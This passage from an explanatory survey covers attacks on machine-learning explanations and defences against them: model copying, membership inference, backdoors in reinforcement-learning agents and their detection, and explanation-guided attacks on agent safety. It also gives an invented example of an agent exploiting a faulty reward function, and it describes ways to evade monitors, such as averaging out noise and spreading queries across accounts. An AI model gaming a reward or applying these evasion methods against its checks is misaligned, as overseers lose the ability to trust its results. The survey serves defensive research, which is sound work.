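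AIRS looks for the steps that contributed most to the reward in one particular run. A neural network with a memory, called a recurrent network, reads the run and produces a summary $x_t$ of each step that takes account of what came before. Two more networks then turn each summary into a number, $g(x_t)$, and a weight, $\theta(x_t)$. Together they predict the final reward:

$$r = \sum_t \theta(x_t)\,g(x_t) + b$$

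Unlike EDGE, AIRS calculates new weights for each run to show which steps mattered. This helps someone investigating a failure, because the step that ruined one run may have been harmless in others.

In an invented example, a simulated intruder finishes with 50 points, which looks like a success. The explanation puts most of the weight on four steps in which the intruder broke into the same computer again. A developer who inspects those steps finds that the reward function gives points for every break-in, including repeats. The total score would not have shown this, because an agent that exploits a faulty reward function scores well.

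Microsoft's response confirms that the real bugs existed, but a careful review of the code might have found them without AIRS. The discovery also didn't depend on Microsoft releasing explanations. Yu and colleagues worked outside the company and needed only the simulator and an agent they could run.

AIRS requires an agent's observations and final rewards, but not its parameters or value estimates, so it is practical for both outside auditors and attackers. Some of the agents that Yu and colleagues explained were attackers, including one that alters malware until it evades detection. Explaining why that agent fails could help a security company test its detector, or help a criminal improve the malware.

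SHINE, a method from Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), uses explanations to weaken backdoors in agents. A backdoor makes an agent act badly when a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of the screen. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't easily train the agent to ignore it. SHINE explains the agent's behaviour to identify the trigger, then retrains the agent to reduce the trigger's effect.

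Yuan and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that this retraining improves the agent's performance when the trigger is present and limits how much its ordinary performance can change. In tests against three common backdoor attacks, SHINE did better than earlier defences. SHINE uses explanations to defend against backdoors, whereas the attackers in the malware study by Severi and colleagues used SHAP to design a trigger. A defender would still need to see the agent misbehave, because explanations of games in which the trigger never appeared contain no sign of it.

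Explanations can also separate danger from lost reward, which summaries based on the agent's action values fail to do. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, train one network to estimate the future reward of each action and another to estimate its risk:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, c_{t'}\right]$$

Here $c_{t'}$ is the penalty for breaking a safety rule at time $t'$, and $\gamma$ gives later penalties less weight. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a narrow bridge, with an estimated reward of 10 and risk of 0.6, or take a longer route, with an estimated reward of 7 and risk of 0.05. The bridge looks better on reward alone, but the developer can see from the risk estimates why the robot keeps falling off.

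Shefin and colleagues grouped similar states and drew the agent's policy as a graph showing each group's estimated reward and risk, and which actions lead from one group to another. They used these explanations to attack an agent, and reduced its safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. After locating the weaknesses, they added a separate safe policy and a shield that intervenes against unsafe actions, which made the agent much safer without retraining it.

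The 72% figure mostly reflects how fragile the agent was, since interfering that often might do a lot of damage even at random times. The graphs' risk estimates were also off by up to about a third. In a user study, people who saw xSRL's graphs understood the agents about as well as people who saw simpler graphs without risk estimates. Both groups did better than people who saw only explanations of single decisions. The risk estimates seem more useful for finding and fixing faults than for general understanding.

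In all of these cases, the defenders computed the explanations themselves. A company could use AIRS, SHINE or xSRL, or make the smaller repairs that EDGE and StateMask made possible, without publishing the results. It would lose only the chance of an outsider noticing something its own staff had missed.

### Is secrecy poor security?

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that depend on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so long as the key stays secret. On this view, a malware detector that fails as soon as attackers see its explanations is itself flawed, and hiding the explanations only delays its failure.

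In several attacks, keeping explanations secret would have deprived honest users of them and barely slowed the attacker. CUTPURSE replaced LIME's bin edges with the attacker's own, and the backdoor attack on malware detectors used SHAP scores that no company had released.

Withholding gradients, however, can make a system harder to attack. In Quan and colleagues' attacks on an image classifier, returning the gradient removed nearly all the protection that came from hiding the probabilities. An attacker with more queries might eventually succeed without the gradient, but the delay can help an operator who watches for unusual activity.

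The analogy with ciphers is also weaker than it looks. Kerckhoffs wanted the key to stay secret, and a model's parameters resemble a key more than a design, so publishing a linear model's gradient is like publishing the key. Replacing a model also protects a lender less than changing a key protects an army, because a new model trained on the same customers would make mostly the same decisions and an attacker's copy of the old one would still be useful.

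The case for openness in software relies on developers usually being able to fix a reported flaw and send the fix to every user. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against assuming that AI research works the same way, because some of the weaknesses it exposes are much harder to fix. They were writing about publishing research, but the argument also applies to explanations. If an explanation shows that a classifier misreads images with a certain texture, there is no single faulty line of code to correct, so the operator has to retrain the model. Retraining may create new faults. After Wu and colleagues retrained agents against one adversary, the agents lost most of their games against ordinary opponents.

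But some faults in learning systems are easy to patch. The CyberBattleSim bugs were in ordinary code, and the shield in xSRL works without changing the agent's network. Releasing an explanation is therefore easier to justify when it exposes a faulty rule or data error than when it reveals weaknesses spread throughout a network.

### Will people game the criteria?

Companies also worry that customers will use explanations to obtain decisions they don't deserve, for example by hiding a debt that a lender said was too high. But US adverse action notices exist partly so that people can improve their credit or correct mistakes, and someone who pays off the debt becomes a safer borrower.

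*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the lender publishes a rule and applicants then change their records if doing so leaves them better off. Suppose applicants to the second lender, which approves when $3u + 4v \ge 20$, will falsify their records by up to one unit of distance to get a loan. One unit in the best direction adds 5 to the score, so everyone whose true score is at least 15 can get a loan.

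The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 25. Only applicants who really score 20 or more can reach it, if necessary by falsifying their records, so the lender can again approve exactly the people it wanted. But honest applicants who score between 20 and 25 are now rejected unless they cheat. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that defending against gaming makes it harder for qualified people to be accepted, and can burden disadvantaged groups the most.

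Hiding the rule can cause a lender to make more mistakes. Applicants can still guess what the lender wants from their friends' experiences, and some will guess wrong. Suppose the lender keeps the threshold of 25 secret, and an applicant who scores 21 spends their effort changing something that doesn't affect the score. The lender then refuses someone it meant to approve. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity" and give conditions under which a lender makes fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

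This result depends on the lender predicting fairly well how applicants will respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested this kind of prediction. Participants could earn money by changing how they used their phones, and the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. Rules that accounted for this difficulty made better decisions than standard machine learning when people knew the rules. A lender could apply the same idea by giving more weight to income it can verify than to details that anyone can invent.

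## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

To defend against attacks, an operator can change how it trains the model, the explanations it returns, the decisions it returns, or who can query the model. A change that protects past customers may not protect the model. Oksuz and colleagues matched defences to the five ways of obtaining an explanation and found that no single defence covers all five.

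### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what an operator releases. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, applied it to explanations. A randomised procedure $M$, such as training a model, is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results $S$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

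Differential privacy limits membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If the attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of records outside the training set and $\delta$ is negligible, the attacker can correctly flag at most 0.16% of training records when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and 0.74% when it is 2. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the multiplier is about 3,000, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

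The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. At each step, the operator works out how each record in a small batch would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise.

Anything computed from the finished model alone has the same guarantee as the model itself. An attacker could collect a million such explanations, or compute their own, without learning more about a training record than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow.

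Strong privacy protection can make a model less accurate and its explanations less useful. Patel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Without privacy protection, it was right 83.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell as the protection got stronger, to 81% with $\varepsilon$ at 10, 74% at 2 and 52% at 0.5, which is barely better than guessing. For a model that classified facial expressions, explanations under the strictest setting marked random pixels as important. With looser settings, they began to highlight pixels around the lips.

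Oksuz and colleagues stress that this guarantee doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Suppose the first lender trains its model privately on 100,000 customers and gets weights of 2.03 and −2.98 instead of 2 and −3. No single customer had much effect on those numbers, but an attacker can still read them from a gradient.

Nor does it protect a new applicant whose SHAP scores an attacker has stolen, because that applicant's record was never in the training data.

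Some explanations also draw directly on real records, which private training doesn't cover. For this case, Patel and colleagues designed a separate method that fits a linear approximation of the system to nearby records and adds noise at every step of the fitting. On the film reviews, with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.1, the five words it ranked most influential included, on average, 3.9 of LIME's top five.

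Every explanation uses up some of the privacy budget. If each one has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, then 1,000 explanations have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10 by simple addition, or about 1.8 by a tighter calculation that adds one in a million to $\delta$. To use less of the budget, the method reuses old explanations for similar cases, or fits a new explanation starting from the most suitable old one. In tests, it used most of its budget on roughly the first 100 requests. After 4,500 requests, it could explain new cases from its earlier explanations alone, less accurately but with no further loss of privacy.

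*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) combines private training with active learning, which puts fewer people's data at risk by training the model on a smaller set of especially informative records. The paper describes a trade-off between leakage, accuracy and the quality of the explanations.

Simpler ways to reduce overfitting, such as stopping training early, can also weaken membership inference. They don't guarantee protection, but the attacks by Shokri and colleagues failed on tables of data that the model had barely memorised.

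### Clipping, masking and adding noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues looked for protection that doesn't require retraining the model. For explanation methods with no settings to adjust, such as a plain saliency map, they change the scores in three steps:

1. Clipping limits extreme scores to a fixed range.
2. Masking sets very small scores to zero.
3. Random noise then blurs what remains.

For example, clipping might change scores of 9, 0.4 and 0.05 to 2, 0.4 and 0.05. Masking would then change them to 2, 0.4 and 0, and adding noise might finally give 1.9, 0.5 and −0.1. The most important feature is still obvious, but nobody can tell how far its original score was above the others.

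For methods that do have settings, such as LIME and SHAP, the researchers searched for settings that leak less. They report that these changes cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of utility of at most 3.3%. They also compared them with DP-SGD. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of outsiders:

| Explanation method | Default | After DeepLeak's changes | With DP-SGD instead |
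|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| Saliency map | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| ProtoDash | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

DP-SGD reduced the models' accuracy by 2.5% to 10% across the three datasets, a loss that DeepLeak avoids. It also did little to protect ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples from a dataset. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers only what comes from the model, so it can't hide records that the explanation displays.

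With $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10, the formal bound would have allowed almost any attack to succeed. The low rates for most methods are therefore experimental results, like DeepLeak's, and a stronger attack might do much better.

The 3.3% figure measures "utility" only as stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose this measure because one based on faithfulness gave inconsistent results across methods. But a blank explanation would be perfectly stable and give the user no information, so an operator would have to check separately that the altered explanations still reflect the model.

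Some explanations still exposed training images. Anchors exposed about one in seven, and Integrated Gradients exposed 15.88% on the traffic-sign dataset, down from 43.52%.

Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt. If a defence adds fresh noise to each explanation, a real attacker could request the same explanation repeatedly and average the results. Averaging 100 results reduces the noise tenfold. The operator could return the same noise whenever it receives the same input, but the attacker could then vary the input slightly to get fresh noise.

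Noise that hides which records a model was trained on may do little to stop attackers from copying the model. It changed the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 percentage points in Yan and colleagues' data-free attack, and moderate noise improved the copies in the AUTOLYCUS experiments.

Protecting the person whose case the explanation describes takes much more noise. Suppose the first lender adds noise of about 10 points to the SHAP score for income. Since each £1,000 is worth two points, a thief's estimate of the applicant's income would typically be wrong by about £5,000. But a true score of −14 might appear as −4 or −24, so the applicant could no longer tell whether income or debt mattered more. Few defences have been tested as completely as noise has against attackers who infer hidden attributes. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Allana and Dara measured faithfulness and accuracy in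 that test as well as the attack's success.

### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) applied differential privacy to the generator that produces counterfactuals. The generator is a neural network that learns to turn any record into a realistic one that gets a different decision. They trained it with clipping and noise, much as in DP-SGD, so that its output would resemble the training data less.

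Private counterfactuals were tested against an attacker who knew nothing about the data and sent random records. The attacker trained a copy to match the target model's probabilities on the counterfactuals. On a credit dataset, with 50 to 200 queries, the copy reached 83% to 87% agreement with the target when the service returned ordinary counterfactuals, but only 60% to 75% when it returned private ones.

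The private counterfactuals helped the attacker very little compared with having none. These are the ranges of agreement as the number of queries rose to 1,000:

| Dataset | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–79% | 60–83% |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% |
| California housing | 59–75% | 59–68% |

On the housing data, an attacker would have done better to ignore the private counterfactuals and train on the random records.

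The defence worked partly because the counterfactuals became less useful. On the credit data, an ordinary counterfactual raised the probability of the desired outcome by 24 percentage points on average, and a private one by 12. On the fraud data, the increase fell from 70 points to 45. Many private counterfactuals may therefore describe changes that wouldn't alter the decision. But on the housing data, private counterfactuals did slightly better than ordinary ones.

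They were also less realistic. On the credit data, they fitted the real records no better than the attacker's random input did. Ezzeddine and colleagues consider this desirable, since random input shouldn't produce a realistic record. But they tested quality only on random input, so the results don't show what advice a real applicant would get.

The privacy guarantee covers individual training records, not the decision boundary, so it doesn't explain the protection against copying. The attack became weaker in these tests, but a different attack could recover more. Ezzeddine and colleagues leave other amounts of noise and other kinds of attack to future work.

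### Choosing which true reason to give

Zhong, Chen and Rudin proposed Faithful Defense for models made of logical rules. Without adding noise, it gives reasons that are completely accurate but disclose as little as possible about the decision boundary.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed two payments or owes more than £15,000. An applicant who has missed two payments and owes £18,000 fails both rules, so the lender can truthfully cite either one. If earlier applicants have learned about the missed-payments rule, citing it again gives an attacker no new information, while citing the debt rule would reveal the £15,000 limit.

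This disadvantages applicants, who may clear up the missed payments and apply again, only to be refused because of the debt. The method also hides the debt rule only until the lender refuses someone for debt alone and has to cite it. It doesn't protect training records or the applicant's own details.

XRand randomly replaces some of the important features in an explanation with less important ones, so that an attacker can't be sure which features most influence the model. It uses local differential privacy, which limits how much the released list of features can reveal about the real one.

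According to Oksuz and colleagues, the defence's published tests cover only attackers who use explanations to design a backdoor. Its effect on copying, membership inference and inversion is unknown. It also wouldn't have stopped the attackers in the malware study by Severi and colleagues, who computed their own SHAP scores.

### Changing the decision output

MemGuard defends against membership inference by adding carefully chosen noise to the model's probabilities. Attackers often train a classifier to recognise the probabilities typical of training records, and the noise is meant to make that classifier less accurate.

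The MemGuard defence doesn't alter the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues tested their pixel-altering attack against a service protected by MemGuard, the attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

Hiding the probabilities altogether has the same weakness if the service still returns gradients. In the earlier logistic example, the service could withhold the probability of 0.818 but return the gradient, (0.298, −0.149). An attacker could then see that the first feature's weight is twice as large as the second's and has the opposite sign.

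An operator has to test its defences against attackers who use decisions and explanations together. Protecting only the explanations is not enough, because an attacker can still use the decisions. If a service offers several kinds of explanation, the operator should test against the strongest attack that combines them.

### Limiting queries

Limits on queries work best against attacks that need many queries. Suppose a service allows each account 100 explanations a month. The data-free attack that needed 2.5 million gradients would take 25,000 accounts to finish in a month. The attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, which used 1,000 counterfactuals, would take ten. One account would be enough for Milli and colleagues' attack, which copied a small image classifier using ten gradients, or for an attack on a linear model, which a single counterfactual can reveal.

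Operators can also look for suspicious behaviour. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures how much a customer's queries differ from one another and raises an alarm if the pattern is unusual. An attacker who needs only a few counterfactuals may look like any other customer, and can spread the queries over several accounts so that no single account stands out. Well-funded attackers may be able to do this on a large scale, as in the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

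Limiting explanations may be more effective than limiting decisions. A lender can reserve explanations for applicants whose identity and income it has checked, since the laws that require explanations don't cover invented applications. Fraudsters can still use real people's identities, but each explanation is then much harder to get.

Some attacks need no queries. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei and Wang, 2026) showed that a set of counterfactuals can be enough for membership inference, even without access to the model. It used attacks designed for synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). A query limit wouldn't stop these attacks if customers had posted their explanations online or a thief had taken them from a database.

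### Deciding who sees which explanation

An operator can give customers plain reasons and reserve gradients, full feature scores and unlimited queries for vetted auditors. Allana and colleagues recommend monitoring, query restrictions and role-based access to explanations.

This avoids a single compromise between the needs of customers and auditors. It also makes the auditors' accounts valuable to attackers, since one stolen password could open everything the public can't see. The operator should therefore give each auditor only what the audit requires and log their requests. Someone also has to decide who counts as an auditor. If the company decides, it can exclude critics, and the journalist collecting refusal letters would probably not qualify.

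Stored explanations need as much protection as the records they describe. An accurate explanation does no harm when only the applicant sees it, because they already know their own income, but it can expose that income to anyone else who obtains it. Encryption, strict access controls and prompt deletion can reduce this risk without making the explanation less accurate, though they can't stop an applicant from sharing it.

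An operator should also test an explanation of a whole model for leaks before publishing it. Oksuz and colleagues report a study by Naretto and colleagues in which simple models published as explanations sometimes revealed more than the models they imitated about which records were in the training data.

### Proving that an explanation is honest

Keeping a model secret makes it easier for a dishonest company to invent explanations. Yadav and colleagues introduced ExpProof in 2025 to address this. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true.

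The company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes which model it is using without disclosing the parameters. With each explanation, it supplies a proof that it ran an agreed version of LIME on that model. A customer or regulator can check the proof but learns nothing from it about the parameters.

Verifying that a company ran LIME correctly protects the recipient from a false explanation, and the check doesn't require the company to reveal its model. It doesn't reduce what the explanation discloses, and it can't correct LIME's faults. The discriminatory classifier that Slack and colleagues built could pass such a check, because LIME gives a misleading explanation of it even when the company runs LIME correctly.

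Explanations can also help an owner prove that someone has stolen a model. In 2024, Shao and colleagues proposed hiding a watermark in a model's feature attributions. The owner trains the model so that, for a few secret inputs, the signs of the attribution scores form a chosen pattern, while the model's decisions stay the same. To check a suspicious model, the owner queries it on those inputs, computes the attributions and looks for the pattern. An unrelated model with random signs would match a 32-sign pattern about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

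The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it is most convincing as evidence of theft when the thief has taken the model's parameters. An attacker who trains a copy from queries has no reason to include the secret inputs, so the copy may not reproduce the watermark's pattern.

### Explanations that attackers work out themselves

Changing or withholding an explanation can't protect a service from attackers who derive their own explanation from its decisions. When a service withheld LIME's bin edges, attackers could calculate their own. When attackers received only summaries of reasoning traces, they could expand the summaries into useful training text.

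Query limits make it harder for attackers to compute their own explanations, since LIME takes 5,000 queries per explanation by default. But once an attacker has a reasonable copy of the model, they can compute as many explanations of the copy as they like without querying the service.

The remaining option is to make the model harder to exploit. Membership attacks reveal little when the model has memorised little of its training data, however the attacker obtains the explanation, and private training can guarantee a limit on what they reveal. Retraining a classifier on adversarial examples with the correct labels can make it harder to fool. But hardening a model can also create new weaknesses, as it did in the agents that Wu and colleagues retrained.

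An operator can also watch an agent for signs of attack while it runs. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, developed a detector for planted backdoors, using the same kind of Gaussian process model as EDGE:

1. The defender records the agent playing in a clean environment and fits the model to these games.
2. During use, the defender inserts the agent's latest states and actions into the recorded games.
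3. The model calculates how uncertain it is about the current step. It should be more uncertain about behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.
4. If the uncertainty is high, the defender treats the step as a possible attack.

The detector doesn't need the agent's parameters and, unlike SHINE, can raise an alarm before the game ends. Across seven games, its average AUC was 0.856 for triggers placed in the agent's observation and 0.859 for triggers made up of an opponent's actions. This means an attacked step would look more suspicious than a normal one about 86% of the time. The detector may still raise many false alarms, because most steps in a long game are normal.

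Guo and Huang tested the detector against backdoors, not against attackers who use explanations to time their attacks. An agent forced into a strange action at a critical moment might also look unusual, but nobody has shown that the detector would catch it in time.

Hardening a model protects it least against copying. Even a private, robust and well-monitored model has to return decisions to customers, and an attacker can use those decisions to train a copy.

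| Defence | Copying the model | Membership inference | Recovering the explained person's data | Fooling or disrupting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | No | Yes, guaranteed if ε is small | No | No |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Weak noise failed | Yes, in tests | Possible, but costs accuracy | Little evidence |
| Private counterfactuals | Yes, in tests | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
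| Faithful Defense | Slows it | No | No | May hide some thresholds |
| XRand | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only against backdoor design |
| MemGuard | No | Fails if explanations are available | No | No |
| Query limits and PRADA | Only if the attack needs many queries | Not if explanations have leaked | Not if the report is stolen | Slows attacks that rely on queries |
| Secure storage of reports | No | Only for leaked reports | Yes, unless the person shares the report | No |
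| ExpProof | No | No | No | No, but exposes invented explanations |
| Watermarking | Helps prove theft afterwards | No | No | No |
| Hardening the model | No | Yes, if it reduces memorisation | No | Partly |
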